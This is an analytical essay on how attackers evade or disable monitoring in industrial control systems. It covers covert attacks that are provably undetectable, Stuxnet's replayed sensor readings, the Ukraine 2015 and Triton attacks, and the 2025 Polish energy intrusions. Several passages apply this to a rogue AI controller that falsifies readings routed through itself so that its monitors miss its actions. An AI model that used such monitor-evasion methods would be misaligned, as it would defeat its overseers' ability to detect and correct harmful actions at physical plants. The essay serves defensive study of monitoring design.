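A watermark exposes a replay because the attacker replaces the sensor's readings entirely. A more capable attacker changes only the part of each reading that would reveal the attack. Suppose this attacker makes the pump deliver 20 units more than it should and subtracts 20 from every flow reading. The watermark's small random changes still reach the pump and appear in the readings, so the watermark test passes. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that in any linear system (one in which the effects of separate causes add up), whether an undetectable attack exists doesn't depend on the watermark. The attacker doesn't even need to know the watermark.

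Under one definition, an attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced exactly the same readings in some normal condition. No detection method can then distinguish the attack from that condition, because the monitor receives the same data in both cases. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) likewise defines detectability by the information that reaches the monitor (here, the commands and the possibly falsified readings) rather than by a particular detector. The same limit applies to monitors that learn normal behaviour from data.

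The pump attack is an example of a covert attack, in which someone alters the commands and removes their effects from the sensor readings. Anand and colleagues note that such attacks are provably undetectable if the attacker knows the system fully and can access both the sensor and the actuator channels. They also note that researchers commonly assume an attacker can manipulate only one of these channels. That assumption may be reasonable for an outsider who has broken into one network link, but not for a rogue controller, which already sends the commands.

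If the monitor also gets its readings through that controller, the controller can report whatever a properly working plant would have shown. It may also have access to the watermark, if that signal passes through it. The monitor can then detect false readings only if the controller makes a mistake in faking them. To detect them more reliably, the monitor needs readings that arrive by a route the controller can't alter and that cover the part of the process that could cause harm. In the pump example, a single independent flow meter would be enough, because it would read 120.

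Additional independent sensors don't help if they are in the wrong place. Pasqualetti and colleagues modelled a thief drawing water from a reservoir in a town water network with seven pressure sensors. The thief adjusts a pump to offset the lost pressure and falsifies the reading at the reservoir. The other six readings are accurate, but the pressure at those sensors doesn't change. The researchers point out that if the operators also measured the flow between the reservoir and the pump, the thief would have to falsify that reading too.

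### Where the linear models fall short

All these results assume linear models, which real plants follow only approximately. Liu and colleagues used a simplified model of the grid that leaves out reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. They left the full model, which is more accurate but much harder to calculate, for later research. Flow in a water pipe isn't proportional to the pressure difference, so the model of the town network is accurate only near the operating point for which the researchers calculated it.

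Errors in the model make detection harder because they produce residuals even when nobody is attacking, so operators have to raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms. Random noise also makes detection harder. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that attacks that are undetectable without noise remain possible with it, and that noise lets attackers hide changes that look like ordinary fluctuations. Their finding that one trusted angle exposes any falsification in the 14-bus grid is therefore too optimistic for a real grid.

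In another respect, the theory is too pessimistic, because it usually assumes that the attacker knows the plant perfectly. Anand and colleagues call this assumption a useful worst case rather than a description of every real attacker. But an attacker whose knowledge is somewhat wrong can still succeed. Suppose a side branch in the three-meter example takes 10% of the flow before the third meter. The monitor's model includes the branch, but the attacker doesn't know about it and adds 20 to each of the three readings. The residual rises by about 1.7, far below the threshold of 6.1. If the branch takes half the flow, the residual is about 9.4 and the alarm will probably sound.

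Watermarks may also work better in a real plant than the proof suggests. The proof relies on the plant responding to the watermark in the same way whatever the attacker does, but a valve that is almost fully open may respond less to a small change than one that is half open. If an attack moves the valve, the response to the watermark changes, and the attacker has to imitate the original response to stay hidden. An outsider would find this difficult, but a rogue controller that has run the plant for years may have recorded enough data to do it.

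## Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackout and Triton

A controller that replaces live sensor readings with recorded ones can, in theory, hide almost anything it does to the equipment. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware written to do this at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2015 wiped the operators' computers instead of showing them false readings. In 2017, intruders used the Triton malware to tamper with a Saudi plant's safety system, which has to work even when all other systems have failed.

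### The protection system at Natanz

Stuxnet, which antivirus researchers found in 2010, targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. The centrifuges are connected in groups of 164, called cascades, and their rotors turn about 63,000 times a minute in a near vacuum. The design was old and rotors kept breaking, so Iran built a protection system that let production continue despite the failures. The control-security consultant Ralph Langner describes this system in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). When a centrifuge began to vibrate, three fast valves cut it off from the pipes, and the rest of the cascade kept running while technicians replaced the centrifuge. If too many centrifuges in one stage of the cascade were cut off, the gas pressure in the others rose, so each stage had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a limit.

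The earliest known version of Stuxnet took over the field controllers that ran this protection system, each of which served up to six cascades. The malware placed itself between the controller's program and the sensors and valves. It waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about a month, and then recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings. During the attack, it played them back in a loop. The controller's program kept running on the recorded readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens showed normal values, and any software alarm that relied on those values did not go off.

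To damage Iran's centrifuges, Stuxnet used the valves that Iran had installed to protect them. It closed these valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, so gas kept flowing in but could hardly get out. The exhaust valves also stayed shut. Langner thinks the attackers did this by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors, though he isn't certain. According to *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, the code was written to let the pressure reach five times its normal value, at which the gas could turn solid.

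The extent of the damage is unknown. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner concedes that the centrifuge problems in international inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues, who worked for the security company Symantec, can't tell whether the valve attack succeeded, but they suspect it fell short of its goal because the attackers later changed their method.

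The attackers' restraint and Iran's stock of spare centrifuges probably limited the harm. The malware closely tracked the condition of the centrifuges, and Langner infers that the attackers meant to stop before a mass failure, which would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. He thinks they wanted the rotors to wear out early and the engineers to blame themselves. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the nuclear programme by two years, and that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed it any longer.

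The account of the code is much firmer than the account of the damage, because more than one team analyzed the malware. Langner (2011) writes that he published the finding about recorded readings in November 2010 and that Symantec confirmed it in February 2011. At that point both had only later versions of Stuxnet, in which the valve attack was incomplete and never ran. Symantec's researchers eventually identified a complete version, which someone had submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. This version showed that the valve attack came first, whereas Langner had assumed that the attackers began with something simple and worked up to it.

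### What the later version showed on the screens

From 2009 the attackers targeted the system that sets the speed of the rotors. Stuxnet sped the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it took 50 minutes to slow them almost to a standstill and bring them back up. This version didn't interfere with the protection system, so the valves would still have isolated a rotor if it cracked. Langner takes this as further evidence that the attackers didn't want a catastrophe.

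Analysts disagree about how the malware concealed the changes in speed. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, it recorded the normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and says that only the valve attack replayed sensor readings. In his account, the malware suspended the controller's program, so the last normal speeds stayed in the controller's memory and monitoring screens that read them would have shown those values. Both may be partly right, because Symantec describes software on the Windows computer that communicates with the controller, while Langner's argument is about the controller itself.

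An operator would have seen little difference between a frozen value and a replayed one, because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. It isn't clear that anyone at Natanz had a screen showing rotor speed, since Langner couldn't find one in photographs and video of the control rooms. Symantec reports that the malware also suspended a routine that may have handled emergency shutdowns. If so, operators who did notice something might not have been able to stop the machines safely.

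A whole cascade of centrifuges changes its sound when it slows from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120, and Langner thinks experienced staff would have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall. Stuxnet could not falsify the sound, but no record has emerged of anyone acting on it.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, at about 3:35 p.m., substations belonging to the regional electricity company Kyivoblenergo began to disconnect. Attackers struck two other distribution companies within the same half hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, and restoring it took several hours. Kyivoblenergo reported that its own outage lasted three hours. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat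 information.

The intruders had been in the companies' office networks for more than six months. They got in through infected email attachments, stole passwords and used them to enter the control networks over the companies' own remote connections. On the day of the blackout, they took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers through the ordinary SCADA screens. Each company used a different control system, and the intruders had learned to operate all three.

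Once the operators had lost control of the substations, the attackers tried to prolong the loss. They wiped workstations and servers so that the operators could no longer monitor the grid. At the substations, they overwrote the firmware of the converters that pass commands from the network to the equipment, so even an operator with a repaired workstation couldn't have closed a breaker from the control room. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges". In at least one company, the attackers had also reprogrammed a backup power supply so that the blackout would reach the company's own offices or computer rooms.

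At least one company also lost telephone contact with its customers, because thousands of automated calls flooded its call centre. SANS and E-ISAC now consider it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers who couldn't get through, although analysts first assumed the aim was to stop them from reporting which areas were dark. Either way, the company lost a source of information about the outage that didn't depend on its SCADA system.

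The attackers may have had no security monitor to disable, since press reports suggest that none of the companies continuously watched its control network for intruders. According to SANS and E-ISAC, even a list of permitted programs, a common defence on operators' workstations, wouldn't have kept the breakers closed, because the attackers used remote-access tools that the companies had approved. The wiping and the overwritten converters delayed the repair but didn't cause the blackout. An attacker can therefore gain from blinding operators even after the attack has been noticed, and a calculation that considers only the chance of being noticed leaves this gain out.

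The companies restored power by switching to manual operation. This worked because the attackers had destroyed computers and communication devices but had only sent the breakers a normal command to open. There are no reports of damage to breakers, transformers or lines. Staff could therefore close the breakers at the substations without the control room, the converters or the SCADA servers. The companies also still had people who knew how to run the grid this way. A more automated company with few field crews could have had to wait for replacement converters, leaving its customers without power for much longer. The control systems took longer to restore than the power, and the US government reported in late February 2016 that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

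The main facts are well established. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on interviews with company staff, and several teams examined the malware. Some early claims turned out to be wrong:

- The first count of about 80,000 customers came from Kyivoblenergo alone.
- Early reports suggested that malware had cut the power by itself. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, from January 2016, still mentioned direct remote access only as a possibility. By March, SANS and E-ISAC had concluded that people opened the breakers by hand, over the remote connection.
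- The public figure of 27 disconnected substations is probably too low, as SANS and E-ISAC point out. Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30.

SANS and E-ISAC deliberately left open who was responsible. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services almost at once, and in July 2021 CISA added to its alert that the US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

A year later, malware cut power in Kyiv without anyone operating the control screens. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) attributes that blackout to Russian military hackers and reports that the malware also tried, but failed, to disrupt protective equipment built into the grid.

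### Triton and the last barrier

The intruders at the Saudi plant came closer to disabling the protection. A safety system shuts the process down only when a measurement crosses a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure in a vessel gets dangerously high once in ten years despite the ordinary controls and the operators, and that the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. An accident then happens about once in a thousand years, or once in ten years if someone disables the safety system. An attacker who also commands the ordinary controllers doesn't have to wait, because they can raise the pressure themselves.

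Operators may not notice a disabled safety system either, since a working one also does nothing visible until it is needed. This is why safety controllers constantly check themselves. Langner notes that they often run on the same hardware as ordinary controllers but have extra features to keep their program intact and tolerate failures. He adds that engineers designed these features to handle breakdowns, not cyber attacks.

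In 2017, intruders installed malware now known as Triton on the safety controllers of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Cary and Cebul report that an error in the malware sent the controllers into their fail-safe state, which shut the plant down without lasting damage. Controllers of this type run the same program on several processors and compare the copies. The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported in December 2017 that the copies had stopped matching. The owner looked for the cause of the shutdown, and the search led to the malware.

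A check meant to detect faulty hardware exposed the attackers, but only because they had made a mistake. Cary and Cebul write that without this error, the attackers would have had access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage. The extent of the damage is harder to estimate because it depends on what other protection the plant has. The safety system is the last barrier that software controls, but some plants also have protection that malware can't reach because it isn't connected to any network, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens under pressure.

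US prosecutors go further in an indictment unsealed in March 2022. They allege that Evgeny Gladkikh, who worked for a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, and others hacked the plant between May and September 2017. The malware was meant to disable the safety system while the system appeared to run normally, but it caused two emergency shutdowns instead. Prosecutors say the group also tried and failed in 2018 to hack the computers of a US company with similar refineries. These allegations would need to be tested at trial.

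The indictment also differs from Cary and Cebul's November 2020 account, which dated the attack to late 2017 and mentioned only one shutdown. If there were two, the first didn't remove the intruders. A fail-safe shutdown protects the plant for the moment, but it looks much like an ordinary equipment fault, and staff who restart without finding the cause give the attacker a second chance.

The fail-safe state also has a drawback, because an attacker who only wants to stop production can do so by causing a fault in the safety system. Havex, a malware family that collects information about control networks, reportedly shut down an industrial plant by accident in 2014, which is how its victims found it. A refinery is safest when it stops, but when an electricity company opens a breaker to protect its equipment, it also cuts off power to its customers.

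### A false picture, no picture and a disabled barrier

| | Stuxnet (valve attack) | Ukraine, 2015 | Triton, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers targeted | Centrifuge protection system | SCADA workstations, servers and links to substations | Safety controllers |
| What operators saw | Recorded normal readings | Workstations they couldn't use, some of them wiped | An unexplained shutdown |
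| What limited the harm | Spare centrifuges, probably the attackers' own restraint | Breakers that staff could close by hand | The controllers' self-check and an error in the malware |
| Best established | How the code worked | How the attackers cut the power | That the safety controllers shut the plant down |
| Least certain | The damage | How many substations lost power | What the attackers would have done next |

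Cary and Cebul compare the first two approaches from the attacker's side. When screens go dark, everyone knows that something is wrong, so an attacker who blinds the operators has to do the damage quickly. False readings give the attacker more time, even enough to repeat the attack month after month. But the attacker then has to anticipate what operators will do, because they soon become suspicious if a plant looks normal but ignores commands.

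Showing operators a false picture also takes far more preparation than wiping their screens. Langner believes Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, since empty centrifuges behave quite differently. Even then, changing the number of centrifuges per cascade, as Iran later did, would have made the valve attack useless. In Ukraine, the attackers needed months of quiet reconnaissance, but they only had to know which button opened a breaker and didn't need a model of how the grid behaves. This suggests defenders will see wiped screens more often than convincing fakes.

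Disabling a safety system does no harm by itself, but it removes the limit on the damage that an attack or ordinary accident can then do. To hide the disabled system for long, the attacker also needs to supply false status information, so in practice the approach partly overlaps with Stuxnet's.

The three attacks call for different defences. An alarm that sounds when a monitor goes quiet would have been no use at Natanz, where the readings never stopped, or in Ukraine, where the operators already knew their monitoring was down. Natanz needed a pressure gauge or speed sensor that didn't report through the infected controllers. The Ukrainian companies needed, and had, a way to act without their computers. For Triton, the question is whether the safety controllers should have been independent enough that no one on the plant's network could change their program.

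### What famous cases leave out

These attacks are famous partly because something exposed them. The complete valve attack was in a public malware collection from 2007, but no antivirus company at the time understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have been discovered if the attackers hadn't followed it with a version that spread far more aggressively. Unintended shutdowns exposed Triton and Havex, and a blackout is impossible to hide. Stuxnet's developers wanted its damage to look like machinery wearing out, and an attack that succeeds at this may never be recorded.

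Intrusions that a monitor catches early are also largely missing from the record, because they rarely get a detailed written analysis. These three attacks therefore can't show how often attackers target monitors, or how often they succeed.

These attacks also don't represent ordinary attackers. SANS and E-ISAC describe the group in Ukraine as highly organised and well resourced, and Langner thinks Stuxnet's intelligence gathering and testing required a state's resources. At the time, Symantec expected few attackers to manage anything similar to Stuxnet. Langner replied that less capable groups wouldn't need to, because they could use some of its techniques on easier and more numerous targets, such as ordinary infrastructure.

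Even within each case, it is hard to separate the effect of suppression from that of the rest of the attack. The Ukrainian breakers were open whether or not the screens worked, and no one can say how much sooner the power would have returned if the attackers had left the computers intact. At Natanz, rotors broke so regularly that a few more failures might have attracted little attention even with accurate readings. In all three cases, people wrote the malicious code or gave the commands, so none offers direct evidence about an AI controller that misleads its own monitors.

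## The attacks on Polish energy plants in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers and the smaller one to about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson, because the intruders asked for no ransom and only wanted to destroy. It published its findings on the farms, the larger plant and the manufacturer in January 2026. The smaller plant took more than three months to investigate, and CERT Polska reported on it separately in August, in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

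Because the attacks belonged to one campaign, comparing their outcomes is probably more informative about the sites than comparing unrelated incidents would be. However, the attackers used different methods at each kind of site, which may also explain some of the differences in outcome.

### One firewall in front of everything

At each farm, anyone on the internet could reach the login page of the substation's combined firewall and remote-access gateway, which required only a password. Many farms had divided their local networks into segments to contain an intruder. But the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall and probably used those rights to obtain an account with access to every segment.

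CERT Polska did not establish how the attackers got these rights, because it couldn't recover complete logs from any of the firewalls. Some of the devices had serious security flaws in the past, some for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password could have given the attackers access to many farms.

Sharing a password makes the worst case much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing any given password. If 30 farms have 30 unrelated passwords, the attacker gets into three farms on average and has less than one chance in 2,000 of getting into ten or more. If all 30 share one password, the average is still three, but the attacker has a 10% chance of getting into all of them on the same day.

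The attackers could reach the RTUs from the firewall, and the ones they attacked still had their factory passwords. At most farms they loaded corrupted software that made the RTUs restart endlessly, and at others they deleted the RTUs' files. They also disabled the converters for the serial link to the grid operator. The farms kept generating power, but the grid operator "could not control or monitor them by their intended design", according to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* reports that some of the damage to control equipment was permanent.

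In two cases, the attackers also shut down protection relays. A relay can isolate a short circuit even when every other computer at the site has failed, but these relays were on the same network as everything else and accepted a default password. CERT Polska notes that the account with that password would have been inactive if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. It doesn't report a short circuit while the relays were down.

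The attackers already controlled the firewall, but they wiped only some of the computers that display the substation's status on site. They logged in to those with a password that they knew, which the installer had set during deployment. The other computers survived because they had a different password, which the attackers tried and failed to guess.

Some devices may have survived by luck. The attack was at least partly automated and went through each network segment in order of address, but it stopped when it failed on a device, so one failure could spare the devices after it. Defenders can't rely on this, because a more careful attacker would fix the mistake.

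The farms' defences also probably don't explain why generation continued. The turbines and solar panels could run without the RTUs, but CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. Unlike the attackers in Ukraine in 2015, who opened breakers before disabling the operators' computers, these attackers left the grid operator unable to monitor or control the farms without cutting any power.

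Polish politicians disagreed about how close the country came to a blackout. A senior minister said it came "very close", according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. The published evidence on the farms supports Tusk. The national transmission operator found no effect on the grid's stability, and analyses cited by CERT Polska indicate that the grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

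A larger attack of the same kind could be more serious. Dragos, a security company that helped respond to the incident, points out that small energy sites often have standard configurations, which make an attack easy to repeat. They also need extensive remote access, tend to have tight budgets and are often too small for security regulations to apply.

### How decoy files stopped the wiper

Intruders were in the larger plant's office network months before the December attack. The earliest traces CERT Polska found date from between March and May 2025. The intruders worked mostly in office hours and connected through the same intermediate computer as the staff, which made them hard to tell apart from ordinary users. They were especially interested in computers with "scada" in their names. In July they copied the plant's entire directory database, which holds the data needed to log in as the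 network's users.

The plant's EDR had already detected a likely attempt to steal passwords. CERT Polska doesn't say whether anyone acted on the warning. Suspicious activity resumed late in the year, although investigators couldn't fully confirm that the same people were behind it.

During this second period, the intruders suppressed one small part of the monitoring. They added a firewall rule that allowed any traffic to a particular device and switched off logging for that rule. They named the rule after an institution that already appeared in the firewall's settings, presumably so that an administrator would overlook it. The firewall's event log still recorded the addition of the rule, so an administrator could have found it by reviewing changes to the settings, but not by looking only for suspicious traffic.

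On 29 December, the intruders sent a wiper, a program that destroys data, to computers across the network. They sent it through the directory server, which normally distributes settings. The antivirus software didn't recognise the wiper, but the EDR stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines.

The EDR relied on decoy files, also called canaries, whose only purpose is to trigger an alarm when a program begins to change them. The wiper overwrote files wherever it found them, so it eventually reached a decoy. The EDR could then block the wiper without any prior record of it, which is why the EDR succeeded where the antivirus software had failed.

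The real files that the wiper reaches before the first decoy may still be lost. If a computer has N real files and k decoys scattered at random, the wiper damages N/(k + 1) real files on average before it touches a decoy. With 100,000 real files, nine decoys would limit the average loss to 10,000 files and 99 decoys to 1,000. A wiper works through folders in a certain order, so decoys placed early in that order would do better. An attacker who can recognise the decoys can avoid them, though, so they protect best when their names and contents look ordinary.

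Decoys also largely avoid the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Staff have no reason to edit a decoy, so even a single change is strong evidence that something is wrong.

The attackers tried again the same day. ESET, the security company that made the EDR product, found three versions of the wiper. Their timestamps suggest that the attackers built the second and third within an hour of each other after the first had failed. ESET thinks the third probably failed as well. The company has an interest in reporting that its product worked, but CERT Polska also concluded that it did.

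Neither CERT Polska nor ESET reports an attempt to switch off the EDR, though the intruders had highly privileged accounts. Perhaps those accounts didn't give access to the EDR's console, or the attackers didn't expect the EDR to react. The case shows that the EDR could stop this wiper, but not whether it could have withstood an attack on itself.

The attackers did get around the EDR on at least one server by booting a different operating system, on which the EDR wasn't running. They then overwrote parts of the server's disks. CERT Polska doesn't say how much data the plant lost this way.

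It is also unclear whether the wiper would have cut off the heat if it had succeeded. ESET found nothing in the wiper that targeted industrial equipment, but cautions that other parts of the attack might have. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That figure is close to the plant's number of heat customers, so it may come from confusing heat with electricity.

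### A stopped turbine and the wrong explanation

The smaller plant is the only site where the attackers are known to have stopped production. On the morning of 29 December, its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water shut down. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the plant assumed their engineers had made a mistake. It informed CERT Polska but didn't report an attack.

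This was a reasonable guess for someone who knew only what was happening at the plant. Suppose a contractor's mistake stops a plant on one maintenance day in 50 and an attack stops it on one day in 10,000. A mistake is then 200 times as likely as an attack. But CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere. If that knowledge raises the chance of an attack to one in 100, a mistake is only twice as likely, and it makes sense to investigate. CERT Polska investigated and now advises companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

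Public assessments from January 2026 also look different now. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm* quotes an ESET researcher as saying they weren't aware of any successful disruption from the attack.

The investigators traced the sabotage to a field controller inside the plant. It contained a mobile modem and communicated with the regional grid operator, but the attackers had damaged it so badly that a laboratory couldn't recover any data. CERT Polska first suspected that the controller had been reachable from the internet. That was wrong, so it worked backwards from the controller and found that the attackers had entered at a wind farm many steps away.

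A private mobile network connected the two sites. A grid operator arranges such a network with a mobile carrier so that devices with the right SIM card can communicate with the operator's SCADA system. These networks are supposed to be isolated from the internet, but this one allowed any device on it to contact any other, so someone who controlled a router at a wind farm could reach a controller at a heat plant.

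The wind farm followed the grid operator's rule requiring a serial link for communication with the RTU, but the rule didn't cover the mobile router's administration page. The router had a second connection, to the network behind the compromised firewall, and the attackers used it to enter the private mobile network. They then found the heat plant's controller, which still had its default password. That controller could reach the plant's SCADA system and the networks of its main equipment.

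The heat plant also had a firewall. The attackers tried to log in to it soon after they arrived and again three days later, but failed both times. By then they were already behind the firewall. The plant's owner had effectively trusted every other device on the mobile network, including those at companies it may never have dealt with. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common when it surveyed companies in Poland, and says that, as far as it knows, it is also widespread abroad.

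The attackers explored the plant's network between 18 and 25 December. They searched it for industrial equipment on Sunday 21 December and connected to three field controllers on Christmas Day. Searches like these stand out on a control network, and the plant's network logs recorded much of the activity. The plant had this evidence for more than a week, but apparently no person or monitoring system used it to raise an alarm. CERT Polska doesn't mention anyone noticing the activity at the time.

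On the day of the sabotage, the attackers entered the network at about 5:30 a.m. and opened the SCADA system's web page. According to the plant's staff, they stopped the field controllers and set passwords so that nobody could restart or reprogram them. They also disabled seven serial converters and three network switches, almost certainly with an automated tool. They left the SCADA page running and returned to it at the end, probably to check what they had achieved.

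Staff began repairs at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Because the staff didn't know about the intrusion, they restored the equipment without closing the route the attackers had used, and a persistent attacker might have stopped the equipment again.

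### What the resets erased

A factory reset deletes the owner's settings from a device, which delays repairs, and often also deletes the log of who connected and what they changed. The attackers used resets for both purposes. They reset every farm firewall that CERT Polska analysed. They reset the wind farm's mobile router about half an hour after leaving the smaller plant's network, and finally reset the firewall through which they had entered.

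At the smaller plant, the operators' repairs also destroyed evidence, because resetting the field controllers erased their logs. Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that the logs couldn't be recovered. CERT Polska therefore has only the staff's account of how the attackers stopped the controllers, and it couldn't determine what the attackers did during the connections on Christmas Day.

The operators had little reason to preserve evidence, because they had to restart a heat plant in winter and believed that a contractor had made a mistake. If the controllers had sent copies of their logs to another machine, the operators could have made a quick repair and still had a complete record.

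CERT Polska reconstructed the route mainly from records that the attackers either couldn't reach or failed to erase. The mobile carrier had logs of connections on the private network, and the heat plant had logs of its network traffic. Investigators could match the times in the two sets of logs. The third source, a record of logins on the mobile router, survived by luck. The router ran an older version of its software, which kept this record for diagnostic purposes even after a factory reset. Newer versions apparently don't, so an otherwise sensible update would have removed this evidence.

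Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said that "what first looked like human error turned into a three-month hunt," as quoted in Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026). The larger plant was easier to investigate because the EDR had stopped the wiper before it destroyed most of the records. The investigators could use logs from the EDR, the firewall and the directory servers to follow the intruders over several months.

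| | Wind and solar farms | Larger heat and power plant | Smaller heat and power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared point of failure | Firewall that was also the remote-access gateway, possibly with passwords shared between sites | Directory server and its privileged accounts | Private mobile network on which any device could contact any other |
| What was lost | Grid operator's view and control; RTUs, some on-site computers and, in two cases, protection relays | Stolen login data and documents; some data on server disks | Steam turbine and water treatment, for a short time |
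| What held | Generation; on-site computers with a different password | EDR with decoy files | The plant's own firewall; backups of the control programs; supply to customers |
| What evidence survived | Parts of the RTU logs and records on some on-site computers | EDR, firewall and directory server logs | Mobile carrier's logs, the router's login record and network traffic logs |

### Two Russian agencies under suspicion

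Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian but have disagreed about which agency they worked for. ESET attributes the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a group commonly linked to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The wiper resembles one that Sandworm used in Ukraine, the attackers distributed it in a way that Sandworm often does, and ESET knows of no other group that has recently used wipers in the European Union. On the other hand, Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland were mostly covert or disguised as ransomware. Dragos, with moderate confidence, named a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

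CERT Polska considered the similarities between the wipers too weak for an attribution. It relied on the servers and routers through which the attackers had connected. These largely matched the equipment of another group, Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which is linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. The group had long been interested in the energy sector, but nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to it before.

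Both attributions could be partly right. ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm and suggests that another group may have broken in first and handed over the access, as happened in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska also connects the FSB-linked equipment to the distribution of the wiper and the damage to the server disks. If there was a handover, Sandworm must have kept using the other group's equipment, or the two groups must have worked together until the end.

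In July 2026, the British government and the EU's member states blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* mentions sabotage of Polish combined heat and power plants. These statements don't include technical evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the governments had additional intelligence or relied on CERT Polska's analysis. The Record reports that Russia denies carrying out such attacks.

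### Would it have been different with AI in control?

Neither of CERT Polska's reports describes any of these plants as run by AI. The damaged equipment consisted of conventional field controllers, computers and network devices. The only trace of AI was in a second wiper that the attackers used at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote the part that overwrites files, because it contained nonsensical comments. That code was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting whole files but was much slower.

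The routes into the plants would be just as useful against an AI controller. An attacker with administrator rights on the firewall or directory server could try to change the AI's settings, falsify its data or cut its connection to the equipment. A plant that replaced its control software with AI but kept its gateway and passwords would still have the same shared points of failure.

Decoy files should also work against an AI agent that starts to overwrite data, because a change to the files triggers the defence regardless of who makes it. They would not help against an AI controller that sets a pump too high, since it could do so without changing a file.

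Staff at the smaller plant mistakenly blamed a contractor for a stopped turbine, and this kind of mistake could become more common at AI-managed plants. Their staff could just as easily blame a model's error, and might retrain or restart the model without looking for an intruder. They could also make the opposite mistake and search for an outside attacker when the model is at fault.

A rogue AI controller would be harder to detect than these attackers. They needed a week to explore the smaller plant, and their searches and failed logins left traces that a network monitor could have found. A controller that already runs the turbine would not need to explore the plant or try to log in, so it would not need to leave such traces.

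## How often security tools are attacked, and what happens when they fail

Case reports like those from Poland can't show how often attackers target security tools. The available counts come mostly from companies that sell security products or services. Some cover break-ins that customers asked the companies to investigate, others cover software flaws that attackers have used, and those from surveys cover what operators report about their own plants.

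### What incident responders count

Unit 42, the response team of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, handled more than 750 major incidents in 2025. Each one had escalated until the customer's own security staff called for help, according to the company's *Incident Response Report* (2026). Sophos (2026), which sells EDR software and monitoring services, based its latest annual report on 661 selected cases that its response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025.

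Both companies emphasise how intruders get in. Sophos found that 67% of intrusions began with stolen passwords or another abuse of someone's identity. Computer Weekly's *Palo Alto Networks* reports Unit 42's finding that preventable gaps contributed to more than 90% of breaches. The gaps included accounts with too many rights, controls that covered only some systems, and limited visibility. Limited visibility is different from suppression, in which an attacker silences a monitor that the owner has installed.

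In November 2023, Sophos published a figure that comes closer to measuring suppression. Log data was missing in nearly 42% of the cases it had studied from January 2022 to mid-2023. In 82% of those, or about a third of all cases, the attackers had disabled logging or wiped the logs. The figure is now old, and it counts missing records rather than silenced alarms. An intruder who wipes a log before leaving hinders the investigation but may not have hidden anything during the attack.

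Responders also see an unrepresentative sample of intrusions, because they rarely hear of attacks that a monitor stopped early and never hear of attacks that nobody noticed. These invented numbers for 1,000 intrusions show how much this can matter.

| | Intruder leaves the monitor alone | Intruder tries to disable the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 800 | 200 |
| Stopped early | 500 | 60 |
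| Never noticed | 100 | 10 |
| Serious enough to call in responders | 200 | 130 |

In this example, 20% of intruders try to disable the monitor, but responders find a disabled monitor in 130 of their 330 cases, or 39%. They might also conclude that the attempt always works, because they never hear of the 60 that failed. The share responders see can also be too low. If companies stopped 190 of the 200 attempts and the other ten became serious, responders would find a disabled monitor in only 10 of 210 cases, about 5%. So even if responders count perfectly, the share of disabled monitors among the cases they investigate isn't a valid estimate for all intrusions.

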